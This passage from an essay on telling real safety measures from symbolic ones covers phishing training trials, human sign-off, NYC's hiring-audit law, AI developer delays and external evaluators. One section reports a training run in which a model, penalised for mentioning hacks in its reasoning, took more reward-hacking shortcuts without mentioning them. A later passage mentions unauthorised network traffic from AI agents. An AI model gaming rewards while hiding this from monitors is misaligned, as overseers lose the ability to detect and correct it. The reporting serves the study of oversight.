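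Suppose we count the harm itself, and that it is also a loss of 100 to the people who suffer it. The expected harm plus the price of the measures is then 5 with neither measure, 6 with the course alone, 4 with the testing alone and 5 with both. The course alone, which the company prefers, is therefore the worst of the four options.

Giving the company credit for the testing would not be enough to change its choice. Even if critics forgave it completely because it had tested its system every week, the testing would still cost 3, the same as the course. Giving less credit for the course works better. If the course reduced the blame only to 60, it would cost 4 in total and lose its advantage.

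The company also has a reason not to find out whether the course works. If a trial showed that it was useless and critics heard about it, the blame would go back up to 100. The company's best option would then be the testing, which costs 4 instead of 3, so it saves 1 by not finding out. Whoever chose the measure is therefore probably the wrong person to decide whether to evaluate it.

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) use the term "symbolic risk management" for carrying out risk management activities as an end in themselves, whether or not they reduce any risk. One sign of it in AI companies, they argue, is a safety review that has no power to veto a release. They are also suspicious of many audits and documents that concern only the model.

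Their argument rests mostly on past disasters, including Chernobyl and the Challenger space shuttle. Studying disasters is a good way to learn how a safeguard can be empty, but it leaves out organisations that had the same rituals and no disaster. The argument is therefore a reason to test measures, but we can't use it to predict which ones will fail.

### The test, in order

The first two steps come before the measure starts, because afterwards people will be tempted to fit the answers to the results.

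1. State how the measure should reduce harm. Write it as a chain of events, such as "the engineer runs the test, sees the fault and stops the release". Somebody can then check each link. If the chain ends at "this shows that we take safety seriously", the measure can only work by being seen, and its supporters should say so.

2. Name a result that would show failure. Kroll and colleagues describe how the risk department of Silicon Valley Bank ran a stress test that revealed the bank's vulnerability to rising interest rates. The department responded by changing core assumptions in the bank's risk model. About two and a half years later, losses linked to rising rates set off the run that brought the bank down. Had the department written down beforehand which result would force the bank to sell bonds, it would have been harder to adjust the model instead.

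3. Compare with a group or period without the measure. Random assignment is best, and introducing the measure in one department before another is often good enough. The two groups must be alike in the ways that matter. Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem in its 737 MAX 8 airliner was safe because it had performed well in a military tanker, but it worked differently in the airliner, and fatal accidents followed.

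4. Count its costs. These include staff time and false alarms, as well as whatever else the organisation could have bought with the money. In the example, the course should have to beat the testing, and beating nothing at all is too easy a standard.

5. Look for harm that has moved out of sight. If a hospital blocks chatbots on its computers, its logs will show that use has fallen to zero. Staff may be pasting patients' notes into chatbots on their own phones, where the hospital keeps no logs.

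Serious harms are often too rare to be used as the result in the second step. If a harm has a 5% chance of happening each year, an organisation with a useless measure still has about a 36% chance of going 20 years without that harm. A clean record is therefore weak evidence that a measure works, and it is better to track something that happens more often and earlier in the chain.

### Phishing training at a health system

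Phishing emails trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. Many organisations send their staff fake ones and show anyone who clicks a web page with advice on spotting the next one. Selling this "embedded training" is a multi-billion-dollar industry. The US health department recommends monthly exercises for medium and large healthcare organisations, and some employers run training to satisfy regulators or insurers. A hospital that skipped it would have to explain why after a breach, so the training can reduce blame whether or not it reduces clicks.

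Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed an eight-month randomised trial at UC San Diego Health, a large American health system, with more than 19,500 employees and ten different fake emails. The health system assigned each employee to one of five groups for the whole trial. Four groups received training if they clicked, either as a page to read or as an interactive exercise, with either general advice or advice about the email they had just fallen for. The fifth group saw only an error page that did not mention phishing, which gave the trial an untrained comparison group that most organisations leave out.

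Training reduced the average failure rate by only 2%. *Phishing Training Falls Short*, Witts's report on the researchers' conference talk, gives 1.7%. The researchers call the absolute difference between the groups extremely low, so the figure is presumably in percentage points. If so, a 1.7-point reduction means that when 100 of every 1,000 untrained employees click on an email, about 83 of every 1,000 trained employees will too. With so many participants, even a difference this small can be statistically significant. The effect is real, but it offers little protection against an attacker who needs only one password.

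The chain breaks in at least two places. Employees see the advice only if they click, and in a typical exercise only about 10% did, so the other 90% got no training that month. Most of those who clicked ignored the page. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and fewer than 24% of users formally completed the material.

The choice of fake email affected click rates far more than the training did. Dull emails fooled 1–2% of recipients, while others fooled more than 30%. An organisation that tracked only its click rate could therefore see a large fall just because someone had chosen less tempting emails. Some earlier studies that favoured training had this weakness, since they measured employees' improvement over time without a control group.

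Interactive training had a more hopeful result, as employees who completed it were 19% less likely to click on a later fake email. But the researchers accept that people who finish an optional exercise may already be more careful, which could explain the difference. Employees who completed the static pages tended to do worse afterwards. The compulsory annual course, which is separate from the fake emails, showed no benefit either, since people who had taken it recently clicked about as often as people who had taken it long before.

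Other trials had roughly similar results. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that embedded training could make people more likely to fall for phishing. According to Ho and colleagues, a later, smaller trial by Lain's group found a small benefit from the training, but employees who only received emails warning of consequences if they failed again did just as well. So the useful part of the training may be the reminder, which an organisation can send for almost nothing.

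The exercises require licences and staff time, and they add stress and fatigue from too many warnings, although most employees who agreed to interviews said they liked them. The fifth step also risks shifting blame onto staff. UC San Diego's own slogan for its staff is "Be a Human Firewall". After a breach, that makes it easy to blame the person who clicked, because they had been trained, and harder to ask why one click could do so much damage.

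Lain and colleagues also found that letting employees report suspicious emails did work. The company detected new phishing campaigns quickly, the extra workload was acceptable, and people kept reporting over long periods. Unlike training, which fails if one careless person clicks, reporting succeeds if one alert person notices the email.

### Human sign-off on automated decisions

Many rules require a person to approve what an automated system recommends. It is easy for an inspector to confirm that the approval step exists, but much harder to confirm that the person would notice a mistake. Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He concluded that people are generally unable to provide the oversight the policies expect, and that the policies therefore lend legitimacy to faulty algorithms.

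Kroll and colleagues reach a similar view by looking at accidents. People who act as a backup to a machine become complacent and lose track of what is happening, because they are not in control until something goes wrong. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars failed to recognise a person with a bicycle and killed them. Prosecutors charged the car's safety driver with negligent homicide, and Kroll and colleagues treat her as a moral crumple zone.

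The triage nurse in the invented hospital, who has six seconds to confirm each ranking, is in a similar position. The nurse is supposed to read the notes, notice when the tool has ranked a patient too low and move that patient up. Nobody can read the notes in six seconds, so the process fails at the first step.

The hospital could test before launch whether nurses catch the tool's mistakes. It could mix 50 old cases that the tool is known to have ranked wrongly into a practice queue and count how many the nurses correct. It should decide in advance what counts as failure, perhaps fewer than 25 corrections. It should also count how many correct rankings the nurses make wrong. Suppose the tool misranks 20 patients in 1,000, and the nurses change ten rankings, fixing two mistakes and introducing eight. The queue now contains 26 mistakes instead of 20, yet a log showing ten interventions would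 look like good oversight.

For the third step, the hospital can have nurses rank the same past cases without the tool, then compare the results from nurses alone, the tool alone and the two together. If the combination does no better than the tool alone, the sign-off adds nothing to safety.

The main drawback is time. At six seconds each, 1,000 confirmations take an hour and forty minutes, but at a minute each they take nearly 17 hours. The extra time may wipe out the savings that justified the tool, so it is easy to see why a hospital would end up with six-second confirmations.

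Once the nurse has pressed "confirm", a wrong ranking goes into the records as the nurse's decision. This hides the tool's error and improves its track record.

Human sign-off can work, though. At Kenwood High School, staff in the safety department cancelled the false gun alert within two minutes, and their district called for police in fewer than 1% of thousands of alerts. Those reviewers had a clear picture, enough time to look at it and the power to stop the process. The alert still caused harm because it reached the principal by another route. Disasters are a poor guide to how often human reviewers succeed, because the mistakes they catch don't become disasters.

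A 1915 rule for factory machines, quoted by Kroll and colleagues, could also improve sign-off. Under the rule, where a worker's action is essential to safety, the design should make it mechanically impossible to continue without that action. A nurse can press a "confirm" button without looking at the patient. If the nurse had to enter a ranking before seeing the tool's, the nurse would have to look. The hospital could feasibly require this for the patients the tool puts at the bottom of the queue, where a mistake is most dangerous.

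### Fewer mentions of shortcuts

AI developers face the same problem when they train models. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking, or getting a high score by exploiting the way a task is graded. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google that accidentally penalised a model for shortcuts that appeared in its written reasoning.

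The company's full safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the results of this small run, which was not part of any released model. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features that suggest hacking became 26% more common in its answers. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

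If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, there were about 46 silent shortcuts at the end for every 11 at the start. Someone who only read the reasoning would have concluded that the penalty worked.

### A six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. In the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he says the delay of at least six weeks is mainly to allow time to improve the security of the model's weights (the files someone would need to steal to copy it) and its alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend). He says no incident prompted the decision.

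The next day, Lifland (2026) published an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. In the group's model, the delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low.

These two statements concern different chains of events. The delay might make the world safer by postponing dangerous AI, or by giving Anthropic time to prepare for its own next model. Two or three days is a negligible postponement. But it is very weak evidence of whether Anthropic will be harder to steal from in January, or its next model better aligned, because staff could do six weeks of useful security work while capabilities advanced almost on schedule.

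The postponement is probably short because other research continues. Amodei says in a footnote that Anthropic's smaller-scale research will make up "some (but far from all)" of the delay (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). That seems to conflict with Lifland's forecast, in which more than nine-tenths of the six weeks disappears. The two may be measuring different things, since Amodei could mean the date of his company's next model, while Lifland means the date of dangerous capabilities. Lifland's group also wants a much longer slowdown, and its estimates are very uncertain.

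A less conspicuous measure from the same announcement has a larger effect in the model because it applies to every new AI model, whereas the six weeks happen once. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making models more capable. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept this up throughout the period when AI comes to do AI research, full automation of that research would arrive about two weeks later and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and finds that a 14-day wait postpones superintelligence by 37 days.

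Anthropic has not said what result would show that the extra preparation time had failed. Amodei says the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, which is better than a fixed date. But "satisfied" could mean almost anything, and the people who decide will also be paying for each further week. It would be more convincing if Anthropic named a result in advance, such as outside specialists failing to reach the model weights in a simulated theft.

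The comparison is hard too, because Anthropic changed several things at once. It has moved dozens of technical staff in recent months, and is now moving more than 100 from the teams that advance its models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Even if the 100 stayed for only six weeks, they would do about eleven and a half person-years of work. Anthropic could have made this move without the delay, or the reverse. If security improves by January, the reassigned staff may deserve more of the credit than the delay.

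A company can announce a delay without using the time well. In September, after Anthropic had temporarily slowed some of its work, Fortune (2026) spoke to Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards. He called the slowdown a good first step but said that companies must use the extra time for "serious preventative controls, which still seem to be missing".

Amodei presents the delay as a large sacrifice because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors did not seem to mind, as Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). This is weak evidence about how much the delay will hurt the company, since it had been public for only eleven days and share prices can move for many reasons on any given day.

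The fifth step here is to ask what Anthropic does with the computing power that pretraining would have used. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would spend the time on their later training anyway, which would make the pause part of its normal cycle. Nobody has produced evidence for this, and another commenter thought such a deception would be so egregious that an insider would expose it. Anthropic could settle the matter more easily by asking the outside evaluators who already review its internal data and interview its staff to report what its computers were doing in December.

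### When being seen is the point

Visible measures can be useful even when they don't reduce harm directly, because people who see a safeguard may behave differently. A burglar may avoid a house with a camera even if the camera is broken. A patient who would otherwise stay away from an emergency department that uses AI may come in because a nurse signs off each ranking. A company that gives something up for safety may persuade its rivals to do the same.

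These effects can happen, but each is a claim about how the measure reduces harm, so it belongs in the first step of the test and has to pass the other steps too. In the worked example, the course costs 1 and the harm is worth 100, so the course breaks even if it deters one harm in five, reducing the chance of harm from 5% to 4%. The warning emails in Lain's later phishing trial were this kind of deterrent, and the researchers could measure how well they worked.

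Reassurance is more dangerous. It helps when people are more afraid than they need to be, like the patient who stays away, but when the danger is real it encourages them to drop their guard. An organisation should therefore establish that the danger is small before reassuring people, and it can't do that with a measure that leaves the danger at 5%.

The best argument for visibility is that it signals how careful an organisation is. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top", in which responsible practices at one company push others to match them. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Almost without fail, he says, those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He gives no figures and has an obvious interest in telling this story, but competition for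 scarce staff could plausibly have this effect.

A signal is informative to outsiders only if a careless company wouldn't bother to send it. The course fails this test because it costs 1 and cuts expected blame by 3, so both careful and careless companies will buy it. Critics who realise this should stop giving credit for the course, but they may not, because a company without one will still look worse than all the others that have one. A six-week delay is more expensive to imitate, so it is better evidence of the company's intentions, but it doesn't show whether the weights are any safer.

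Amodei's race favours the practices that are easiest to see, because candidates can only tell other companies about practices they have heard of. If rivals copy the six-week delay but not the 14-day wait or the transfer of staff, they may copy the part that achieves least. Anthropic could reduce this risk by publishing in January what it tried during the delay, including anything that didn't work, and what improved.

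## Choosing what people are held accountable for

The company in the last example bought a useless online course because critics gave it credit for doing so. If they had instead asked how often engineers tested the system and what happened after a failed test, the course would not have protected the company from blame. Regulators, boards and customers therefore influence what an organisation does by choosing what to hold it accountable for.

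Organisations are commonly held accountable for only one of five things: the threats they miss, the amount of activity they can count, holding a certificate, staying within limits they wrote themselves, or whatever an inquiry concludes after a disaster. An organisation that wants to protect itself will respond to each arrangement in a fairly predictable way. The arrangements differ partly in whether people answer for the result or the method, a distinction psychologists have tested.

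### Answering for the result or for the method

Judges look at how things turned out under outcome accountability, and at how the person made the decision under process accountability. If the hospital manager switches off her triage tool, judges of the outcome ask how many patients came to harm, while judges of the process ask whether she read the warning carefully and thought about the delays.

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed the existing experiments and found that accountability can reduce people's biases, make no difference or make them worse, depending on the ground rules. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist, later said in Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. The ones that help require people to answer to an audience they respect and whose views they don't know, without feeling any pressure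 to defend what they have already said or done. A manager whose chief executive has promised the board large savings from the tool does not meet these conditions, because she knows what her audience wants to hear.

In laboratory experiments, people tend to make better decisions under process accountability, where they must explain their method, than when they are judged on results. They are less likely to keep putting money into a failing project, for example, and they estimate probabilities more accurately. But Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, doubt that these results carry over to organisations. Participants in most of the experiments did not know which methods the judges approved of, so they had to work out what they could defend. Employees usually do know the approved method, and can follow it even when it is a bad one. The experimenters may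 also have shown more respect to the people they judged on method. Those people typically expected an interview about their reasoning, while many of those judged on results only received a bonus.

*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) reports a much longer test. In a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency, 1,850 people spent ten months estimating the probability of events such as a North Korean missile test, across 137 questions. The researchers trained everyone in the same forecasting methods, then randomly assigned them to one of three kinds of accountability. Outcome forecasters answered only for their accuracy. Process forecasters answered for the quality of their reasoning and effort, and the researchers promised that bad luck would not lower their scores. Hybrid forecasters answered equally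 for both.

The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between a forecast and what happened. Lower scores are better. Someone who puts 75% on the right answer to a yes-or-no question scores 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125, while someone who says 50% scores 0.5 whatever happens. The table shows the score for each group's average forecast and how often a written explanation persuaded an outside reader to change their own forecast.

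| Forecasters answered for | Brier score of the group's average forecast | Explanations that changed a reader's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.277 | 8.2% |
| Both (hybrid) | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |

The outcome group was the most accurate, and its lead over the process group grew during the tournament. Differences in individual accuracy were much smaller, and hybrid forecasters did about as well individually as outcome forecasters. Process forecasters wrote the most persuasive explanations, but the readers they persuaded gained no more accuracy than readers persuaded by forecasters from other groups. A board may likewise find a manager's case more persuasive when she has to justify her method, without becoming better informed.

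Chang and colleagues also compared forecasters held accountable for outcomes with forecasters who were not held accountable for anything. The unaccountable group did far worse, scoring 0.41 against 0.28, but the two groups were not well matched. The unaccountable group also received no feedback, so part of the gap may come from the other group learning their scores.

Differences in feedback may also explain some of the main result. Outcome forecasters got an accuracy score each time a question closed, about three times a month. Process forecasters could see how each question turned out, but got a detailed breakdown of their accuracy only at the end.

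Forecasting tournaments suit outcome accountability because they have many questions with clear answers that arrive fairly soon. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a thesis that Tetlock supervised, found that accountability generally did not improve performance on very unpredictable or politically charged tasks, and sometimes harmed it. A hospital can check thousands of triage rankings against what happened to the patients. A developer makes only a few decisions a year about whether its model could help somebody build a weapon, and may never learn whether they were right. It seems sensible to judge the hospital's rankings mostly by results and the developer's decisions mostly by method, and to consider both wherever results exist.

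### Penalties for missed threats only

A hospital that is held accountable only for missed threats will switch off its triage tool at the first rumour, and a bank that is fined only for unreported crimes will report nearly everyone. Adding blame for false alarms helps only if the blame for each error is in proportion to the harm. On the busy night, leaving a faulty tool running did five times as much harm as switching off a sound one, so the manager should expect five times as much blame for leaving a faulty tool on. Her hospital could raise the blame for needless delays from 1 to 20, or lower the blame for a death from 100 to 5. Either change moves her blame threshold from 1% to 17%, which is the harm threshold. Lowering the blame is probably better, because the hospital will never get the ratio exactly right, and a manager with less to fear will give more weight to her patients.

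Blaming an organisation for both kinds of error is not enough if the blame alternates between them. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, describe American agencies that critics blame for both false alarms and missed threats. They call this "accountability ping-pong" and argue that it rewards bureaucratic symbolism over real reform. An agency in that position has good reason to correct whichever error caused the last scandal, even if doing so makes the other more likely.

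They propose agreeing on measures of accuracy that separate how likely an event is from how much it matters. A hospital could ask everyone who assesses a warning about an AI tool to write down the probability that it is real before anyone decides what to do. If the manager writes 5% and the tool proves to be sound, her Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.005. A colleague who wrote 60% scores 0.72. One result may be luck, but after forty warnings the hospital would know who tends to panic and who is complacent. Staff could then debate separately how much delay is worth accepting to prevent a death. The drawback is that someone must find out whether each warning was right, including those that everyone dismissed.

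### Counts of activity

Suppose a developer's board asks for 4,000 hours of safety testing before each release. Testers will reach 4,000 hours, but the target doesn't discourage them from spending those hours on easy-to-run tests that the model is likely to pass. Similarly, a hospital committee that must show how many AI tools it has reviewed can raise its count by reviewing the simplest ones first or splitting one product into three.

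Counts can be hard to interpret even when nobody is cheating. A 2026 state audit found weaknesses in how New York City governs its use of AI, including its reliance on agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). A city spokesperson responded that the latest annual report had documented a record number of algorithmic tools. A record number may mean agencies have become more open or are using more AI, and it doesn't show how many tools they left out.

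The forecasting tournament gives another reason for caution. An activity that accompanies good work when nobody is rewarding it may be a poor thing to reward. Half of each process score came from counts, such as how often people updated their forecasts and how many links they put in their explanations. The researchers chose these counts because they had been associated with accuracy in the previous three years, and did not tell forecasters exactly which activities earned points. But the group held accountable for them was the least accurate of the three. The other half of the score and the slower feedback may also have contributed, so the counts may not be the cause.

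Counting the decisions that changed after somebody challenged them is better than counting how often a safety team stopped something. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for keeping people in control of advanced AI, prefers the first count because frequent stops may reflect either careful supervision or bad work earlier on. Teams can inflate this count too, by proposing something reckless so that they can withdraw it. An outsider should therefore also read a random sample of decisions, including some that nobody challenged.

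### Certificates, and New York's law on hiring software

In July 2023, New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses an automated tool to choose between candidates must hire an independent auditor every year to compare how the tool treats people of different races and genders. It must also post the report on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

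Five months after the law took effect, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators look for these documents as a job seeker would. Of the 391 employers they checked, only 18 (about 5%) had posted an audit and 13 (about 3%) had posted a notice to applicants.

Nobody can tell whether these figures show mass law-breaking. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human discretion. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers could buy the same software and only one be covered, depending on how each describes its hiring process. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and the law offers no formal way to challenge that decision.

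An employer for which the students found nothing may therefore use no such tool, have never heard of the law, have decided that its tool isn't covered, or still be looking for an auditor. It may have finished an audit and hidden the result, or complied in a way the students couldn't see, by emailing its notices or posting the audit on an obscure page. If the law covered only 20 of the 391 employers, the 18 posted audits would mean that 90% had complied. If it covered 300, the figure would be 6%. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance".

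The penalties give employers a reason to stay silent. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 a day for a violation, or $547,500 over a year, though the law doesn't specify whether a violation means one tool, one job posting or one applicant. A discrimination case brought by a federal regulator or a private litigant can cost much more, and a published audit could supply the evidence. No federal body has offered a safe harbour that would protect employers from some penalties if they published their audits.

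This may explain why nearly all the audits that the students found were favourable. American employers often use a rule of thumb that a group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group. If software advances 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio is 0.7, which suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 requires an employer to publish the ratio but not to reach 0.8 or fix the software. An employer with a ratio of 0.95 loses little by publishing it, while one with 0.7 has a strong incentive to decide that the law does not apply. The published audits would then look good even if much of the city's hiring software was unfair.

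The number of public audits has grown slowly. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick and colleagues collected every one they could find by early November 2024. They found 44 reports, some covering several audits.

In December 2025, New York's State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the city's AI hiring law. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance checks, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had particular trouble spotting violations by employers that did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to the Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

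The law relies on complaints, but applicants who don't know that software rejected them have no reason to complain. Enforcement may improve, since Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

Christopher Hood anticipated this problem in a 2007 article, which argued that when people want to avoid blame, transparency rules may achieve nothing, cause side effects or achieve the reverse of their purpose. New York's law could do all three. An employer that declares itself outside the law carries on as before. Others may pay lawyers to describe their hiring process so that the software's score appears to count for less. Employers that would have tested their software privately may decide not to, because an unfavourable result could be used against them in court.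 Hood suggested that where such problems are serious, something other than "bureaucratic" transparency may be needed. A report posted in a fixed format seems bureaucratic in this sense, since nobody has to answer questions about it.

The city could repair the law by requiring every employer above a certain size to file a yearly declaration, signed by a named manager, stating which hiring software it uses and why it thinks the law does or doesn't cover each tool. An employer that filed nothing would then clearly have broken the law, and one that filed a false declaration would have lied to a regulator. Inspectors with the power to demand records could check a random sample. A safe harbour could protect an employer that publishes a bad ratio and corrects it within, for example, six months. But the city would have to process thousands of declarations from employers with nothing to report, and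 an overly generous safe harbour would excuse discrimination.

The same weakness can appear in any scheme that lets an organisation decide whether the rules apply to it. If a hospital requires safety certificates only for "high-risk" AI and lets departments classify their own systems, departments will tend to classify few of their systems as high-risk.

### Safety limits that a company writes for itself

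Several leading AI developers have written their own rules on how much danger they will accept, and they judge for themselves whether they have followed them. A developer that wants to protect itself can word a limit so vaguely that it never clearly crosses it, or revise the limit as a new model approaches it. A revision may also be sincere, since people who have worked on a model for a year may conclude that the limit was too strict.

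Outside review is the usual remedy. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating AI research. The nonprofit evaluator METR reviewed the argument and updated its May 2026 review because Anthropic planned changes to the report, so the review seems to have improved the text. But the reviewers depended on the company's goodwill. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR's assessment of a later report, was based only on the report itself, and Anthropic could veto or redact it. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Even an unused veto may influence reviewers, since they know about it while they write.

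Both Anthropic and OpenAI have since let outsiders in. The safety organisation Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a finished model shortly before release is too late, because some of the worst risks arise while the company is using the model internally. Apollo has an interest in this argument, because it wanted embedded evaluation work and has since got some from OpenAI, but the argument seems sound.

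Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to employees'. Anthropic also works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, which have less access and more limited rights to publish. In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, the last two of which study how models work internally.

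| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the assessor | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| What the assessor can see | Roughly what an employee can see | Whatever the agreed scope covers |
| Who publishes | METR, and Anthropic cannot veto | Each assessor, though OpenAI can request a delay |
| What the company can remove | Non-public information | Confidential information |

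The first results from inside Anthropic show how much the last row matters. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The evaluators could state their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. Much of the removed evidence was also open to more than one interpretation, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on points where another expert might disagree.

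Anthropic may well have had good reasons, since the speed of its research is closely tied to its commercial secrets. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four developers, needed far fewer caveats. Apart from exceptions it notes, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. An assessor with better access will rely on more confidential evidence, so the company can remove more.

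The most valuable term in METR's agreement is therefore the right to disclose that Anthropic removed something and whether the findings depended on it. Without that right, the November assessment might have looked poorly supported, or readers might have assumed that it contained all the important evidence. At present Anthropic decides which facts are too sensitive to publish, and some of those facts may also embarrass the company. A public body could go further than METR by reading the full version and ruling on whether each redaction was justified.

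The company also gains influence by choosing its assessor. Anthropic's criteria for independence require evaluators to hold no shares in the company, but an evaluator that wants access again next year still has a reason to be agreeable. In Bovens's terms, METR can question Anthropic and pass judgement on it, but any consequences have to come from whoever reads the report. Rosenbacke and colleagues wrote in October that no developer had yet described who outside the company could stop anything.

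### Judgement by inquiry once the outcome is known

An inquiry starts from a disaster and works backwards, so hindsight makes the warnings look clearer than they were at the time. Someone who expects an inquiry can protect herself by avoiding the decisions most likely to go wrong, as in Rosenbacke and colleagues' example of a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. Or she can make the risky decision and keep anything that could be used against her out of the written record.

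An AI company could avoid blame by turning away high-risk customers and by keeping concerns out of writing. A supplier of triage software might refuse to sell to hospitals with the oldest and sickest patients, although those hospitals might benefit most. Its engineers might raise doubts about the software by phone because a lawyer has warned them that investigators can read their emails. The supplier would then have a cleaner record but know less about its own product.

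Organisations can correct asymmetric accountability by judging decisions on what people knew when they made them. *Who Can Say No?* proposes a public review after a serious failure. Reviewers would ask whether the decision-makers disclosed the evidence, stated how uncertain they were, answered the warning in writing and refrained from retaliating against the critic. Decision-makers could then defend a reasonable decision that turned out badly, but not ignoring a warning without giving a reason.

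Reviewers who know that a decision ended in disaster will find it hard to ignore the outcome. An organisation could give the same file to a second panel that doesn't know what happened, mixed in with files on decisions that turned out well. If the second panel finds the decision ordinary and the first reviewers find it reckless, hindsight probably explains much of the difference. This works only if people wrote down their reasons before the outcome was known, and they are more likely to do so if earlier reviews treated honest records fairly.

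### A name, a supervisor and two clocks

Rosenbacke and colleagues combine several of these remedies into three measures for AI developers. They expect companies to only partly adopt each one, and describe what partial adoption would look like.

Under the first measure, a named person owns every consequential decision. Before anyone acts on a decision, a record shows who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision, who made it and whether it can still be undone. A supervisor sees the full record, but the public sees only a summary without the challengers' names, so that junior staff can object safely. The measure also covers AI agents, which are programs that keep acting on an instruction after the person who gave it has moved on. Each agent has a named owner, a written purpose and an expiry date. If a company does this badly, the record has no consequences and the name is "decoration".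 Staff may also log objections after the decision to make it look as if somebody listened.

The second measure is a supervisor inside each company who has the same access as an employee, is financed by a fund the companies share, and can halt a short list of actions. These would include starting a very large training run and letting AI agents operate outside a closed test environment. In a half-adopted version, the supervisor is only an evaluator with a new title, because the contract's exceptions grow to cover everything important or the company words the triggers so that they never apply. The researchers suggest asking who can dismiss the supervisor and who pays their pension.

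The third measure is a pair of published clocks. One shows how long the company took to build a model, and the other shows how long an independent team took to finish a review whose contents that team had fixed in advance. The company would also publish a rule about which checks must be complete before it takes the next big step. The researchers cite a 2026 incident at OpenAI, in which engineers noticed some unauthorised network traffic from AI agents in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. A company can manipulate the clocks by starting the first one late or narrowing the review. Readers may also mistake a good ratio between the two times for evidence of safety, although a review's length does not determine its quality.

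For now, the researchers ask companies only to publish their decision records, who holds which powers, and their deadlines. Giving an outsider the power to stop something would require a contract, and making that power last would require a law. They expect every company to express support and most to publish something, but they also expect much of it to be fluent and impossible to check, and investors to conclude that somebody has dealt with the problem. They would therefore reject any response that lacks a name, a date, a number, or a stop that somebody has used or tested. A company that has never tested a stop can still pass if it admits this.

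That last requirement is the strongest part of the proposal, because a test under outside observation is harder to fake than a policy document. There is little evidence for the rest. The researchers collected fifty older mechanisms, from football referees to quarantine, and accept that the theories they cite do not prove the measures will work. Three of the four researchers also work on tools for this kind of decision review.

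The first measure could make some organisations worse. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask who can say no and who answers for saying yes, which would mostly expose people who go ahead despite a warning. That would help with the executive who released his model because nobody was likely to trace the harm to him. But the researchers want hospitals to keep the same records, and the manager with the triage tool already expects far more blame for leaving it on than for switching it off. Her hospital's register would need to record just as prominently each time somebody switched a tool off, who made the decision, and how many patients waited longer.

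## Writing guidance that does not become a cover

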